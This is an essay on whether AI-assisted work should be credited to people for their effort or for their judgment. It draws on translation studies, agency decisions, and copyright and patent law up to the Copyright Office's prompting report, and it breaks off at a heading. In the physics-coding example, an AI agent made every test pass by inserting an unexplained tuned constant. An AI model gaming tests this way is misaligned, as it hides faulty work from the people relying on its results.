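# Effort-based and judgment-based criteria for crediting human contribution to AI-assisted work

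## Effort, judgment and the purposes of credit

People now produce many texts, images, computer programs and official decisions with AI systems. Institutions such as copyright offices, scientific journals, employers and courts have to decide how much of the result to credit to the person, and they face a choice between two main criteria. An effort-based criterion credits a person for the time, labour or number of actions they put into a work or decision. A judgment-based criterion credits a person when their own assessment, made for reasons, shaped it.

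The two tests rarely gave different results when a person had to do everything by hand, because painting a portrait or drafting a ruling took both labour and decisions. An AI system can now supply most of the labour, and sometimes the decisions too. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection model over 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third. The detector misclassifies some pages, so these figures are better evidence about the web as a whole than about any one author.

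Governments and courts also use AI-written text in official decisions. The British Home Office uses one tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to answer caseworkers' questions about country policy. Alsherif and Deen (2026) warn in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that because both tools write new text, they can leave out facts that bear on a claim. In the United States, two federal judges retracted court orders in 2025 after their staff had used AI to draft them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants. The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the final rulings. Judges signed their clerks' drafts long before AI, but a human drafter had usually at least looked up the law. A signature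 on an AI-drafted order shows that the signer accepted it, but little about what else they did.

### Three kinds of effort

Research on machine translation offers a useful breakdown of effort, because many translators moved from writing translations to correcting machine output well before chatbots arrived. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma, 2021) follows Krings's 2001 division of effort into time spent, operations performed (keystrokes and edits) and mental exertion. Researchers cannot observe mental exertion directly, so they infer it from pauses and eye movements.

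In one experiment, professional translators translated some of 200 English sentences from scratch and corrected machine drafts of the others. Correcting took 63% less time and 59% fewer keystrokes, and human raters found no discernible difference in quality. A strict effort test would therefore give the translator well under half the credit for an equally good translation. One of the ten translators accepted 68% of the machine's sentences unchanged, and the researchers excluded that person's data. A keystroke count cannot show whether this translator read each sentence and judged it good or accepted it without checking.

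The size of an edit is also a poor guide to the judgment behind it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) notes that, in translation research, small changes can take substantial judgment while large ones may be largely mechanical. Mental exertion is the kind of effort closest to judgment, but it is a measure of how hard someone works, not of whether they reach a sound view. A tired beginner may strain over a file for an hour without forming any view of it, while an experienced officer may reach a sound one with almost no strain.

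### Three conditions for judgment

The judgment-based criterion requires that the person formed their own assessment, that they had reasons for it, and that the result would have been different had they judged differently. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, defends a closely related account for creative work. The account builds on meaningful human control, a philosophical standard under which a system must respond to human reasons and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understands it. On Cao's account, authorship depends on whether a person's reasons kept shaping the work, however many steps a machine carried out. Cao considers this an important but not sufficient condition of authorship, and does not offer it as a legal test.

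An assessment can be a person's own even if someone else proposed it. Teachers and markets influence every artist's taste, and Cao sees no loss of agency when an AI output changes a creator's mind, provided the creator can question the change and reject it. Ye (2026) makes a similar argument about peer review in *When No One Owns the Judgment*. A reviewer may adopt an objection that a model generated if they have assessed it independently and can defend it from their own understanding of the paper. This condition is harder to apply than it sounds, because AI can influence the judgment itself. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that an AI system can do this by shifting a decision-maker's attention and confidence, without changing who is formally responsible.

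The reasons need not be eloquent. A designer may be able to say only that something in the picture is wrong, but for Cao this can still function as a reason if it shows up consistently in what the designer rejects and revises. Eloquence proves little, since people can invent a reason after seeing a result they like. A working reason differs from an invented one in that it affected the work while it was under way.

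A person can have counterfactual influence over a result without changing anything. Suppose a benefits officer reads a machine's draft refusal, thinks it correct and approves it unchanged. The officer still had influence if they would have stopped the refusal had they found it wrong, and the agency would have let them. Let R(j) be the result when the person reaches judgment j. The person has counterfactual influence if R(j) differs from R(k) for some other judgment k that they could realistically have reached. An officer whose objections never affect the final letter has no influence, even if the objections are good. An officer who decides by tossing a coin affects results without assessing the drafts.

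If three members of a panel all vote to refuse, none of them could have changed the outcome alone. Taken literally, the test would then lead to the odd conclusion that nobody's judgment counted. The natural fix is to apply the test to the panel as a whole, or to ask whether each vote would have decided the outcome if the others had split.

Judgment in this sense is different from having the first idea. A person may type the opening prompt and contribute nothing after it, or may start from a machine's suggestion and develop it in a direction the machine had not proposed. Judgment is also different from having the final say, because someone can pick the final image from a set without any view of what the picture should be. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that in official decisions, a person who must click "approve" every time, and does so without genuine judgment, does not become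 an overseer by clicking. Being answerable afterwards does not show that a person exercised judgment either, because answerability comes with a role. The two American judges had to answer for errors they had not caught.

### Four cases

Combining the effort and judgment criteria gives four cases. Each case has two examples, an image-maker who works with an image generator and a benefits officer who reviews a decision that an AI system has drafted.

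| Case | Image-maker | Benefits officer | Credit for effort? | Credit for judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long work with judgment | Spends two days on a book cover, rejecting version after version because the light does not suit the story, and redraws the central figure | Spends ninety minutes on the file, finds that the draft overlooked a medical letter, and changes the refusal to an award | Yes | Yes |
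| Long work without judgment | Enters 300 variations of a prompt over a weekend and keeps whichever picture the software ranks highest | Spends ninety minutes opening documents and correcting spelling, then signs without forming a view of the claim | Yes | No |
| Brief work with judgment | Sees from the first output that the figure should face away, because the poem is about leaving, gives one instruction and stops | Heard the claimant the day before, reads the draft for four minutes, sees that it uses the wrong month's income, and reverses it | No | Yes |
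| Brief work without judgment | Types one line and posts the first picture | Clicks "approve" after ten seconds | No | No |

Under both criteria, long work that involves judgment earns credit and brief work without judgment does not. The criteria conflict when the work is long but involves no judgment, or is brief but does involve it. The table is a simplification, since effort and judgment both come in degrees, but most real disputes about AI-assisted work concern one of those two cases.

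Nevada's unemployment appeals show how hard it can be for an outsider to tell which case applies. A referee hears the parties, and an AI system then drafts the ruling. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), an official said that drafting takes two minutes and the referee's check another three to five, and that referees know what to look for because they took part in the hearing. An agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review takes 10 to 30 minutes. State senator Skip Daly told the same outlet that people get used to such a tool and then grow comfortable with it. This is a worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Review time alone does not settle the matter, because a referee who sat through a long hearing may exercise more judgment in five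 minutes than someone who missed it would in thirty.

Software development offers a better-documented example of brief work that required judgment. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) records 57 sessions in which a physicist supervised an AI agent writing code to predict how galaxies cluster. For 33 of them, the agent adjusted coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics. A general instruction to reconsider the design changed nothing. Then the physicist supplied the missing idea, that a certain damping effect depends on the angle to the line of sight, and the agent rebuilt the calculation in one session, reducing errors from 8–86% to 1–2%. Later, the agent made every test pass by inserting a tuned number, 0.27. The physicist asked what the number represented in the theory. It had no theoretical basis, and the correct formula took three lines of code.

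This is a single project, and the person who made the interventions also classified them. Nguyen does not rule out that a different agent would have found the damping effect unprompted. The decisive moments count as brief only if one leaves out the 12 working days around them and the training that made them possible. A defender of the effort-based criterion could fairly reply that the labour behind a quick judgment was done in advance. But the test would then have to credit work done years before the project began, which no record of the project contains.

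### Contributions that dissolve

Both criteria depend on being able to say what the person contributed. In *Nobody Did This*, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is always possible. They use the term "contribution dissolution" for the blurring of attribution, originality and accountability when AI agents take part in forming ideas. In their terms, a worker who prompted, reviewed and accepted a text may have procedural ownership of it without substantive authorship that would hold up under questioning. A log of the process records what the worker did, but it cannot show whether the central framing was theirs or whether they could defend it.

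Workers themselves may not remember which parts of their work came from AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up solutions to problems and write a sentence on each, with a chatbot's help at some stages and without it at others. A week later, the participants tried to recall which ideas and sentences had come from working with the chatbot. The odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower than for wholly human work when the idea came from AI and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the idea came from the person and AI wrote the sentence. Participants also overestimated their own accuracy.

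Even with perfect memory, people could not always divide credit into shares. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) observes that in mathematics, a person's reformulation of a problem may enable an AI system to generate a lemma (an intermediate result), which may in turn enable the rest of the person's proof. If each step was necessary, each had full counterfactual influence, and the shares add up to more than the whole. This is not a problem for the judgment-based criterion, which requires only that a person's judgment made a difference, because several contributions can make a difference at once. Its main weakness is that judgment is harder to document than effort. Time and edits leave countable traces, but Ye argues that even a complete trace of contributions cannot show whether a reviewer has taken responsibility for a judgment.

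### What credit is for

How much the disagreement matters depends on the purpose of the credit. In *Credit Where It's Due*, a study of how workplaces and the law attribute work, Fisk (2006) finds that attribution rewards people, disciplines those whose work is unacceptable, tells buyers what quality to expect and ties products to the people behind them. Fisk also separates owning a work from being known as its maker. American patent law, for example, requires an application to name the true inventor even when an employer will own the patent. For AI-assisted work, it helps to distinguish four purposes: property, professional reward, blame and assurance of oversight. These overlap with Fisk's list.

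A property right in a work lets the owner stop others from using it. Lawmakers can grant that right for labour or for creative choice, depending on what they want to encourage.

Professional reward serves largely to inform employers about what a worker can do. Fisk notes that an employer can test a typist by watching but cannot test knowledge workers that way, so a record of past credits stands in for the test. Credit for hours will mislead an employer when the job calls for judgment, though effort is reasonable to reward when the job calls for stamina. Effort-based norms can also give people who exercised judgment a reason to hide how they worked. Ye draws on interviews that Xiao and colleagues conducted in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often kept quiet about using AI because colleagues might take it for laziness.

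Unlike credit, blame can be deserved for a judgment a person failed to make. An officer who approves a wrongful refusal in ten seconds is to blame even if they exercised no judgment. Effort matters here as a sign of care, and such a quick approval is good evidence of carelessness. Cao, citing Porsdam Mann and colleagues, writes that users of AI are blamed for harmful outputs more readily than they are given full credit for good ones. Some of this asymmetry is defensible if blame depends on a duty to check and credit depends on having shaped the result.

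Assurance of oversight concerns whether a person will catch the machine's errors in future decisions, such as the next claim or bail hearing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls oversight effective when it reduces the frequency and severity of harms, and it includes the risks that human intervention itself introduces. By that standard, judgment has to be good as well as influential. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need. Oversight therefore requires some effort, because reviewing takes time, but effort does not supply the expertise, evidence, authority or protection that reviewers also need.

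An agency owes ninety minutes' pay to an officer who spent ninety minutes on a file but never formed a view of the claim. If the claim was wrongly refused, the officer deserves some of the blame, though perhaps less than a colleague who never opened the file. But the agency cannot offer those ninety minutes to the claimant as proof that a human checked the machine's decision.

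## Labour, creative choice and conception in copyright and patent law

Courts and legislatures had to choose between rewarding labour and rewarding judgment long before people used AI. Copyright and patent law both grant property rights, and in most countries both now lean towards judgment, though not exactly the judgment-based criterion set out above. The best-known argument for rewarding labour is older than copyright.

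### The labour argument

The English philosopher John Locke published it in the *Second Treatise of Government* in 1689, two decades before Britain passed the first copyright act. Locke was writing about land and food, and later writers carried the argument over to books and inventions. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Each person owns their own body.
2. A person who owns their body also owns the labour it does.
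3. Someone who works on a thing that nobody owns mixes their labour with it.
4. The thing then becomes theirs, as long as they leave enough, and as good, for everyone else.

Immanuel Kant rejected self-ownership because a person is not a thing and only things can be property. A Lockean can instead make the weaker claim that each person has the right to decide what their body does. But someone's right to decide whether to dig does not by itself give them a right to what the digging produces, so the second premise loses some of its support. Locke also allowed labour to belong to someone other than the labourer, as in his example of a servant who cuts turf that becomes the master's. Someone who runs an image generator could try to claim the machine's work in the same way, but the argument would then no longer reward human effort.

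The third premise depends on the metaphor of mixing labour with an object. Jeremy Waldron objected in *Two Worries About Mixing One's Labour* (1983) that labour is an activity, and an activity cannot be an ingredient of an object as flour is of bread. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked why mixing should lead to ownership at all. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea has mixed what they own with what they do not own, and the natural conclusion is that they have wasted their juice.

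Defenders of labour-based ownership can argue that labour usually makes things more valuable, and that the worker deserves something for this. In *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada traced labour-based copyright to this "Lockean theory of 'just desserts'". Edwin Hettinger pointed out in *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989) that much of the value of a book or an invention comes from the work of earlier people. The worker may also deserve a reward without deserving ownership, since a fee or public thanks might be enough.

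Wendy Gordon argued in *A Property Right in Self-Expression* (1993) that the condition about leaving enough for others matters for writing, even though one person can read a poem without using it up, because people can be worse off if they lose the use of something that has become part of their culture. The condition is hardest to meet for facts. If the first person to record a town's addresses owned them, a second person could not find another set that was just as good.

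A Lockean need not accept an effort-based criterion. The Supreme Court of Canada observed that a natural-rights theory of property is also compatible with rewarding only creative work.

### The telephone directory

Under the doctrine of sweat of the brow, labour alone could earn copyright, whether or not the work showed literary skill or originality. In 1922 an American appeals court illustrated this with the example of someone who walks every street in a town and writes down who lives in each house and what they do for a living. The court explained that this person should have copyright in the resulting directory, even though anyone else could have collected the same facts. A rival who wanted to publish an updated version had to walk the streets again instead of copying the first directory.

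The practical argument for the "sweat of the brow" doctrine is that collecting facts is expensive and copying them is cheap, so a compiler without protection may never recover the cost. The US Supreme Court nevertheless rejected the doctrine in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991).

Rural, a Kansas telephone company, published a directory with about 7,700 white-pages listings. Feist published a larger directory, with 46,878 listings across 11 telephone service areas, and offered to pay each area's telephone company for its data. Only Rural refused, and Feist used its listings anyway. Feist dropped several thousand that fell outside the area its directory covered and hired people to check the remaining 4,935, often adding a street address. Even so, 1,309 listings in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had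 planted to detect copying. Rural argued that Feist should have gathered the data itself by going door to door or surveying people by telephone, and the lower courts sided with Rural.

Justice O'Connor's opinion for the Supreme Court began with the US Constitution, which lets Congress protect the "Writings" of "Authors". An author is someone who originates something, and a person who reports a fact does not originate it. A census taker, for example, discovers the size of a population but does not create it. A compiler of facts can therefore be the author only of their selection and arrangement, and only if the compiler made those choices independently and with at least a little creativity.

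Rural's directory failed this test. It listed the name, town and number of everyone who had applied for a telephone, and state regulation may have dictated even that selection. Alphabetical order was too conventional to count as creative. The Court wrote that "copyright rewards originality, not effort". It acknowledged that it may seem unfair for others to use a compiler's work without paying, but held that copyright exists to promote progress in knowledge, and that making each compiler start from scratch wastes effort.

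The result in *Feist* was easy to defend as fair. Rural had collected its data with little effort, because anyone who wanted a telephone had to supply a name and address. Feist's own staff may have put more work into checking the listings than Rural had put into collecting them. But the Court's reasoning applies equally to someone who collects data by walking every street, and that person would have a much stronger complaint of unfairness.

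Originality in this sense can require less than the judgment-based criterion, because even a slight creative spark is enough and the author need not have had reasons for it. It also excludes some kinds of judgment. If an employee worked out that one of Rural's listings was wrong and found the right number, they would have exercised judgment, but the corrected number would still be a fact that anyone could copy.

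### A machine-made picture

*Feist* relied partly on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*, an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court decided whether a picture made with a machine could have an author. The New York photographer Napoleon Sarony had sued the company for putting 85,000 copies of his portrait of Oscar Wilde on sale. The company argued that a painter or engraver puts an idea into a picture, whereas a camera merely transfers the features of whatever is in front of it.

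The Court based its answer on what Sarony had done before the exposure. He had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies, light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The photograph gave visible form to this conception, so Sarony was its author. The justices did not discuss how long the sitting had taken. They accepted that the company's argument might be right about "ordinary" photographs but did not decide the question. Using a machine therefore did not settle authorship either way, and the photographer had to prove the intellectual contribution.

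The opinion also discussed an English case from the year before, *Nottage v. Jackson*. The owners of a London photographic business had arranged for the Australian cricket team to be photographed and sent an employee to do it. The court decided that the employee was the author. One of the judges, Brett, described the author as the person who comes as near as possible to being the cause of the picture, by putting people in position and arranging the scene.

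The two cases suggest asking whether someone who uses an image generator is more like Sarony or more like the owners who ordered a photograph and left the rest to someone else. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output (discussed in the next section).

### Skill, judgment and free choices

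Courts in Britain and Canada long used a test that combined labour and judgment. In the classic version, given in the headnote to the Federal Court of Appeal's earlier ruling in *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2002), the author had to create the work independently and show at least a minimal degree of skill, judgment and labour in selecting or arranging the material. The test works well enough when a person has contributed all three, but it gives little guidance when someone has worked for weeks and exercised almost no judgment.

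Legal publishers sued the Law Society of Upper Canada because its library photocopied their law reports for lawyers and judges. When the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, Chief Justice McLachlin held that sweat of the brow was too low a standard for originality and creativity too high, and required "skill and judgment" instead. Skill means using one's knowledge, developed aptitude or practised ability. Judgment means using one's capacity to form an opinion or evaluation by comparing options. The exercise of both must be more than mechanical, so changing the font of an existing text does not produce an original work.

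The publishers' headnotes (the short summaries above each ruling), topical index and compilations passed this test. The publishers had no copyright in the judges' reasons by themselves. The library still won, because its copying was fair dealing for research.

Of all the copyright tests, the Canadian one comes closest to the judgment-based criterion, since it requires a person to have compared options and reached a view. McLachlin wrote that exercising skill and judgment will necessarily involve intellectual effort, but this makes effort a by-product rather than the basis for the right. In practice, the test may differ little from American law. A Canadian court would also regard an alphabetical list of every telephone subscriber as mechanical. Judge and Gervais describe an earlier argument that courts in many countries were converging on something like the American "modicum of creativity",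 even where they used other words.

The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a work to be its "author's own intellectual creation". Copyright Literacy's *THJ v Sheridan* (2024) quotes the law professor Eleonora Rosati, who summarises the court's decisions as requiring more than skill, labour or effort. The author must have made "free and creative choices" that give the work a personal touch.

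Britain adopted this standard while it was a member of the EU and has kept it, although the older test stayed in use for some time. *THJ Systems v. Sheridan* (2023) concerned charts displayed by financial software. The trial judge found that designing them had taken enough "skill and labour" to qualify for copyright. According to Wolters Kluwer's *UK Court of Appeal rules on copyright in GUIs*, Lord Justice Arnold said on appeal that this was the old test and that the European one is more demanding. The charts still met the European test, but Arnold thought they involved little creativity and that their protection was therefore narrow.

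Creative Commons' *UK Court Clears Path for Open Culture to Flourish* quotes another part of the ruling, which denies protection where technical considerations, rules or other constraints "leave no room for creative freedom". Creative choice differs from judgment here, because a benefits officer who applies complicated rules correctly to a difficult file may exercise excellent judgment without having any creative freedom. The European test was designed for works such as poems and photographs, and would be a poor test of whether an official had thought about a claim.

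### The British rule for works without a human author

British law also has a rule that requires neither labour nor creative choice. Section 9(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. Whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" counts as the author, and protection lasts 50 years. In *Nottage v. Jackson*, by contrast, the London owners did not become authors by making the arrangements.

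According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers in 1988 wanted the rule to give companies the confidence to invest in artificial intelligence. They had in mind valuable products such as weather maps and statistical data, which did not clearly qualify for copyright. The government now thinks the author of a work made with a general-purpose AI system will usually be the person who entered the prompt. Someone who types one line and posts the first picture could therefore own the copyright for 50 years, although they would earn no credit under either the effort-based or judgment-based criterion.

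The rule may not work as written. It covers only original works that have no human author, but courts now define originality by a human author's creative choices. Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, asks how the rule fits with the originality requirement and what could justify it. The government thinks a court is unlikely to deprive the rule of all effect, because Parliament plainly meant it to have one. But courts have hardly tested it. According to City Law Forum's *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works (CGW) in THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2024), both the developer of the software and its user claimed the charts in the *THJ* litigation under section 9(3). The word "arrangements" could describe what either of them had done.

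The original justification has also weakened. Computer-generated works were difficult and expensive to produce in the 1980s, but an AI system can now produce them in large quantities at very little cost. The government therefore doubts that anyone still needs a copyright incentive to make them. It also notes that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without such a rule. In its consultation, 78% of those who answered the relevant questions in the online survey opposed keeping the protection. Many of the responses came from the creative industries, so this is weak evidence of wider opinion, but AI companies did little to defend the protection either. OpenAI told the government that removal would not affect it, because it does not claim copyright in its systems' outputs. Some respondents suggested shortening the term to between two and ten years, to reflect how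 little effort these works now take.

In March 2026 the government proposed to abolish the protection unless evidence of its value emerges, while keeping ordinary copyright for works that people create with AI assistance. It has not yet changed the law, and section 9(3) is still in the official revised text of the Act, which lists no outstanding amendments. In the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright*, dated 13 October 2026, the chair of the culture committee complained that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take.

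### A separate right for investment

Protection for weather data depends less on section 9(3) than it did, because the EU created a separate right for databases in 1996 and Britain adopted it. Under the EU's Database Directive, a person or company that makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it for 15 years. The investment can be money, time, effort or energy, so the directive expressly rewards labour that copyright does not protect under *Feist*. The database need not be original, although an original selection or arrangement can also earn copyright.

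The EU database right is probably the best legal answer to the complaint of the person who walks the streets collecting entries for a directory. It lets compilers recover their costs without treating them as authors, and it lasts for a much shorter time than copyright. But the right belongs to whoever took the initiative and the financial risk, which will often be an employer rather than the people who collected the entries.

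In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the European Court of Justice also limited the kind of effort that counts. It held that only the cost of finding and collecting existing data qualifies, not the cost of creating data. The board had drawn up its lists of runners as part of organising races, so the cost of doing so did not help its claim. Rural might have faced the same difficulty in Europe, because it assigned its subscribers' telephone numbers itself.

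British copyright law makes a similar separation for some recordings and broadcasts. The UK government calls these "entrepreneurial works", and the law protects the producer's investment in them regardless of creativity. A recording of birdsong gets much the same protection as a recording of music. Legislators can evidently reward effort without calling the person who made it an author.

### Who conceived the invention

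American patent law treats the person who conceived an invention as its inventor. In its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) defines conception as forming in one's mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be a particular solution to the problem, not just a general goal or research plan, and clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experiment. Carrying it out, for example by building the device or testing the drug, is called reduction to practice. Doing this for someone else's complete idea does not make a person an inventor.

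The Office takes much of this standard from *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), which shows how much skilled work can be excluded from inventorship. Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with the compound AZT. They sent it to researchers at the National Institutes of Health, who found that it worked against the virus in human cells. For five of the six patents in dispute, the appeals court held that the company's scientists were the only inventors, because they had formed the complete idea before the results came back and did not need to know that it would work. The government researchers' tests did not count towards inventorship, even though they were indispensable to anyone who wanted to use the drug.

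In February 2024 the Office issued guidance on inventions that people make with AI. As Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) describes, it relied on the *Pannu* factors, a test that courts had developed for deciding which members of a team are joint inventors. Under that test, each person must:

- contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
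- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention;
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Although the first factor mentions reduction to practice, courts treat conception as the test for inventorship. The 2024 guidance applied the factors even to someone working alone with an AI system, so the Office weighed the person's contribution against an invention to which the system had also contributed.

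The Office withdrew all of this guidance in November 2025. It reasoned that only human beings can be inventors, so a person who works alone with an AI system has no possible co-inventor and the test for joint inventors does not apply. That person must instead have conceived the invention under the ordinary standard. When several people work together with AI, the *Pannu* factors still apply, but only among the people. The Office classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they generate ideas. Examiners should reject any application that names an AI system as an inventor, and the Office will not accept a priority claim based on a foreign application whose only named inventor is an AI tool.

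Patent practitioners were still treating the 2025 guidance as current in March 2026, when Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026) explained it to fellow practitioners in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*. The guidance changed USPTO policy but not court precedent, as Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* points out.

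It is unclear whether the change makes patents easier or harder to get. The ordinary standard requires the person to have had the complete invention in mind, whereas under the 2024 approach a lone researcher could qualify through a significant contribution, so calling AI a tool may be less generous to applicants than it seems. For example, a chemist might ask an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein and receive a full structure with instructions for making it. The chemist started with a goal, which is not conception. Reading the answer gave the chemist a definite idea, but the guidance does not explain whether learning a complete solution from a machine counts as forming that idea.

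An 1853 ruling that the Office cites could support a lenient reading, because it held that Samuel Morse was still the inventor of the telegraph even though he had taken information from books and experts. But Morse had put that information together into a telegraph, while the chemist received the finished solution. The stricter reading therefore seems to fit the precedents better, and it would leave the molecule with no inventor.

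The result might be the same if the chemist had received 200 structures and chosen one for excellent reasons. That choice would clearly involve judgment, but perhaps still not conception. Similarly, under the guidance on plant patents, noticing that a plant is unique and reproducing it is not enough, because the inventor must also have contributed to its creation. Copyright has a theory more favourable to people who recognise a good result, authorship by adoption, which a later section discusses.

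Examiners will rarely have to settle such cases, because the Office generally presumes that the inventors named in an application are the true inventors. Disputes are more likely to reach a court years later, when a competitor tries to invalidate the patent. The chemist would then need a specific description of the invention showing what they had in mind and when, which a record of long hours with the AI system would not provide.

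## Whether repeated prompting makes a person an author

People who make pictures with an image generator often write a prompt, look at the result, change the wording and try again, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Officials and judges in the United States, China and Japan have considered whether this process can earn copyright in the final picture. None of these countries treats a large number of attempts as enough by itself, but they differ over how much the revisions can count as evidence of authorship.

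American courts have so far settled only the easiest case, whether a program can be the sole author of a work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture and named his program, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the program, but the court did not consider this argument because he had given it up before the Copyright Office. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) points out that the ruling left open how much a person must contribute. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

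### The Copyright Office's reasoning

In its January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office addressed whether repeated prompting makes a person an author. It began with the rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. A prompt mostly conveys ideas. A very detailed one may contain expression, and its wording may even qualify for copyright as a text, but that copyright would not extend to the picture generated from it.

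The Office considered cases in which one person had told another what to make. In one, a man gave a printer such specific directions for combining a set of maps that the printer only had to transcribe them, and the court held that the man was the author. In another, an organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, but this did not make it an author. The outcomes depended on how much the person following the instructions had to add. The Office concluded that current AI systems add far too much to count as transcribers, though it accepted that a future system might give users enough control to be authors.

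To illustrate this, the Office ran an experiment with Google's chatbot Gemini. It asked for a professional photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and gave about twenty details of weather, lighting, framing and image quality. The picture had the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the "highly detailed wood" it requested. Gemini chose the cat's breed, pose and expression, which the prompt didn't specify, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

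Finally, the Office considered the time, expense and effort of revising prompts irrelevant, because the Supreme Court had rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine in *Feist*. It also found no material difference between how a system handles a revised prompt and a first one. It described repeated revision as "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them.

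The cat experiment supports the claim about single prompts better than the claim about revision. It shows that one prompt leaves many features of a picture open. But the Office did not ask Gemini to remove the hand or add the wood, so the experiment does not show whether a persistent user could have corrected the picture. In comments on the Office's inquiry, professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag took a more generous view of detailed prompts, arguing that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception.

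The Office does not object to the use of AI in itself. One artist, Kris Kashtanova, drew a masked face with roses by hand, gave the drawing to an AI system and asked for a photorealistic version. The Office registered the result, but the registration covered only the human drawing that remained clearly perceptible in it, not the realistic lips, lighting and shadows. Kashtanova therefore obtained copyright protection with one drawing and one prompt, though thousands of prompts without a drawing might not have been enough.

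Kashtanova made the images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* by trial and error, using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The US Copyright Office decided that Kashtanova was not the author of those images, but it registered the book's text and the selection and arrangement of the images alongside the text.

### Prompting and painting

The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association objected that someone who keeps entering prompts until the picture matches what they want is no different from a painter who keeps dabbing paint on a canvas. In its view, authorship depends on control over the final work, even if each step is unpredictable. Painters also do not know exactly how a brushstroke will look until they make it.

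The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until it lands on something the user likes. The Office largely agreed. It said that an artist can leave something to chance and still be the author, provided the artist carries out the idea and determines most of the expression (the next section discusses its comparison with Jackson Pollock). In the Office's view, a person who stops prompting has accepted the system's interpretation of their instructions, but has not authored it.

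The number of attempts is an ambiguous measure of a user's contribution. If a user never changes the prompt and each attempt has the same probability *q* of producing an acceptable picture, the expected number of attempts is 1/*q*. A user who needs 624 attempts on average therefore has a success rate of about 0.16% per attempt. Such a user is demanding and patient, but their prompt does little to produce the picture they want.

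The calculation changes if the user learns from each result. Someone who sees that the figures are too small and asks for larger ones may raise *q* at the next attempt. The Office's dice metaphor therefore fits a person who resubmits the same words much better than one who corrects specific faults, although even the second person may leave most of the picture to the system.

The painter still has an advantage over many users of image generators, because each brushstroke adds to what is already on the canvas. A painter who dislikes the sky can repaint it and leave the faces alone. If a new prompt replaces the whole picture, the user may get a better sky and lose the faces. The comparison with painting therefore depends on whether the tool lets a person keep the parts they have already approved.

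Image generators now give users more control. In a footnote to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers acknowledged that models released in early 2025 offer some ability to edit an image step by step in plain English, but said their case did not concern such models. The Office had also said in its report that better control might call for a different conclusion. It warned that control could also decrease, because some systems rewrite a user's prompt before generating anything, which adds a step between the user's words and the picture.

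Better control alone might not make a person an author. An art director who sends an illustration back forty times, each time with a precise and well-reasoned correction, has exercised judgment, but the illustrator is normally still the author. Under the judgment-based criterion, the director deserves credit for shaping the picture, and an employer would be right to value that contribution, but authorship under American copyright law depends on who turned the idea into a particular expression.

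### Allen v. Perlmutter

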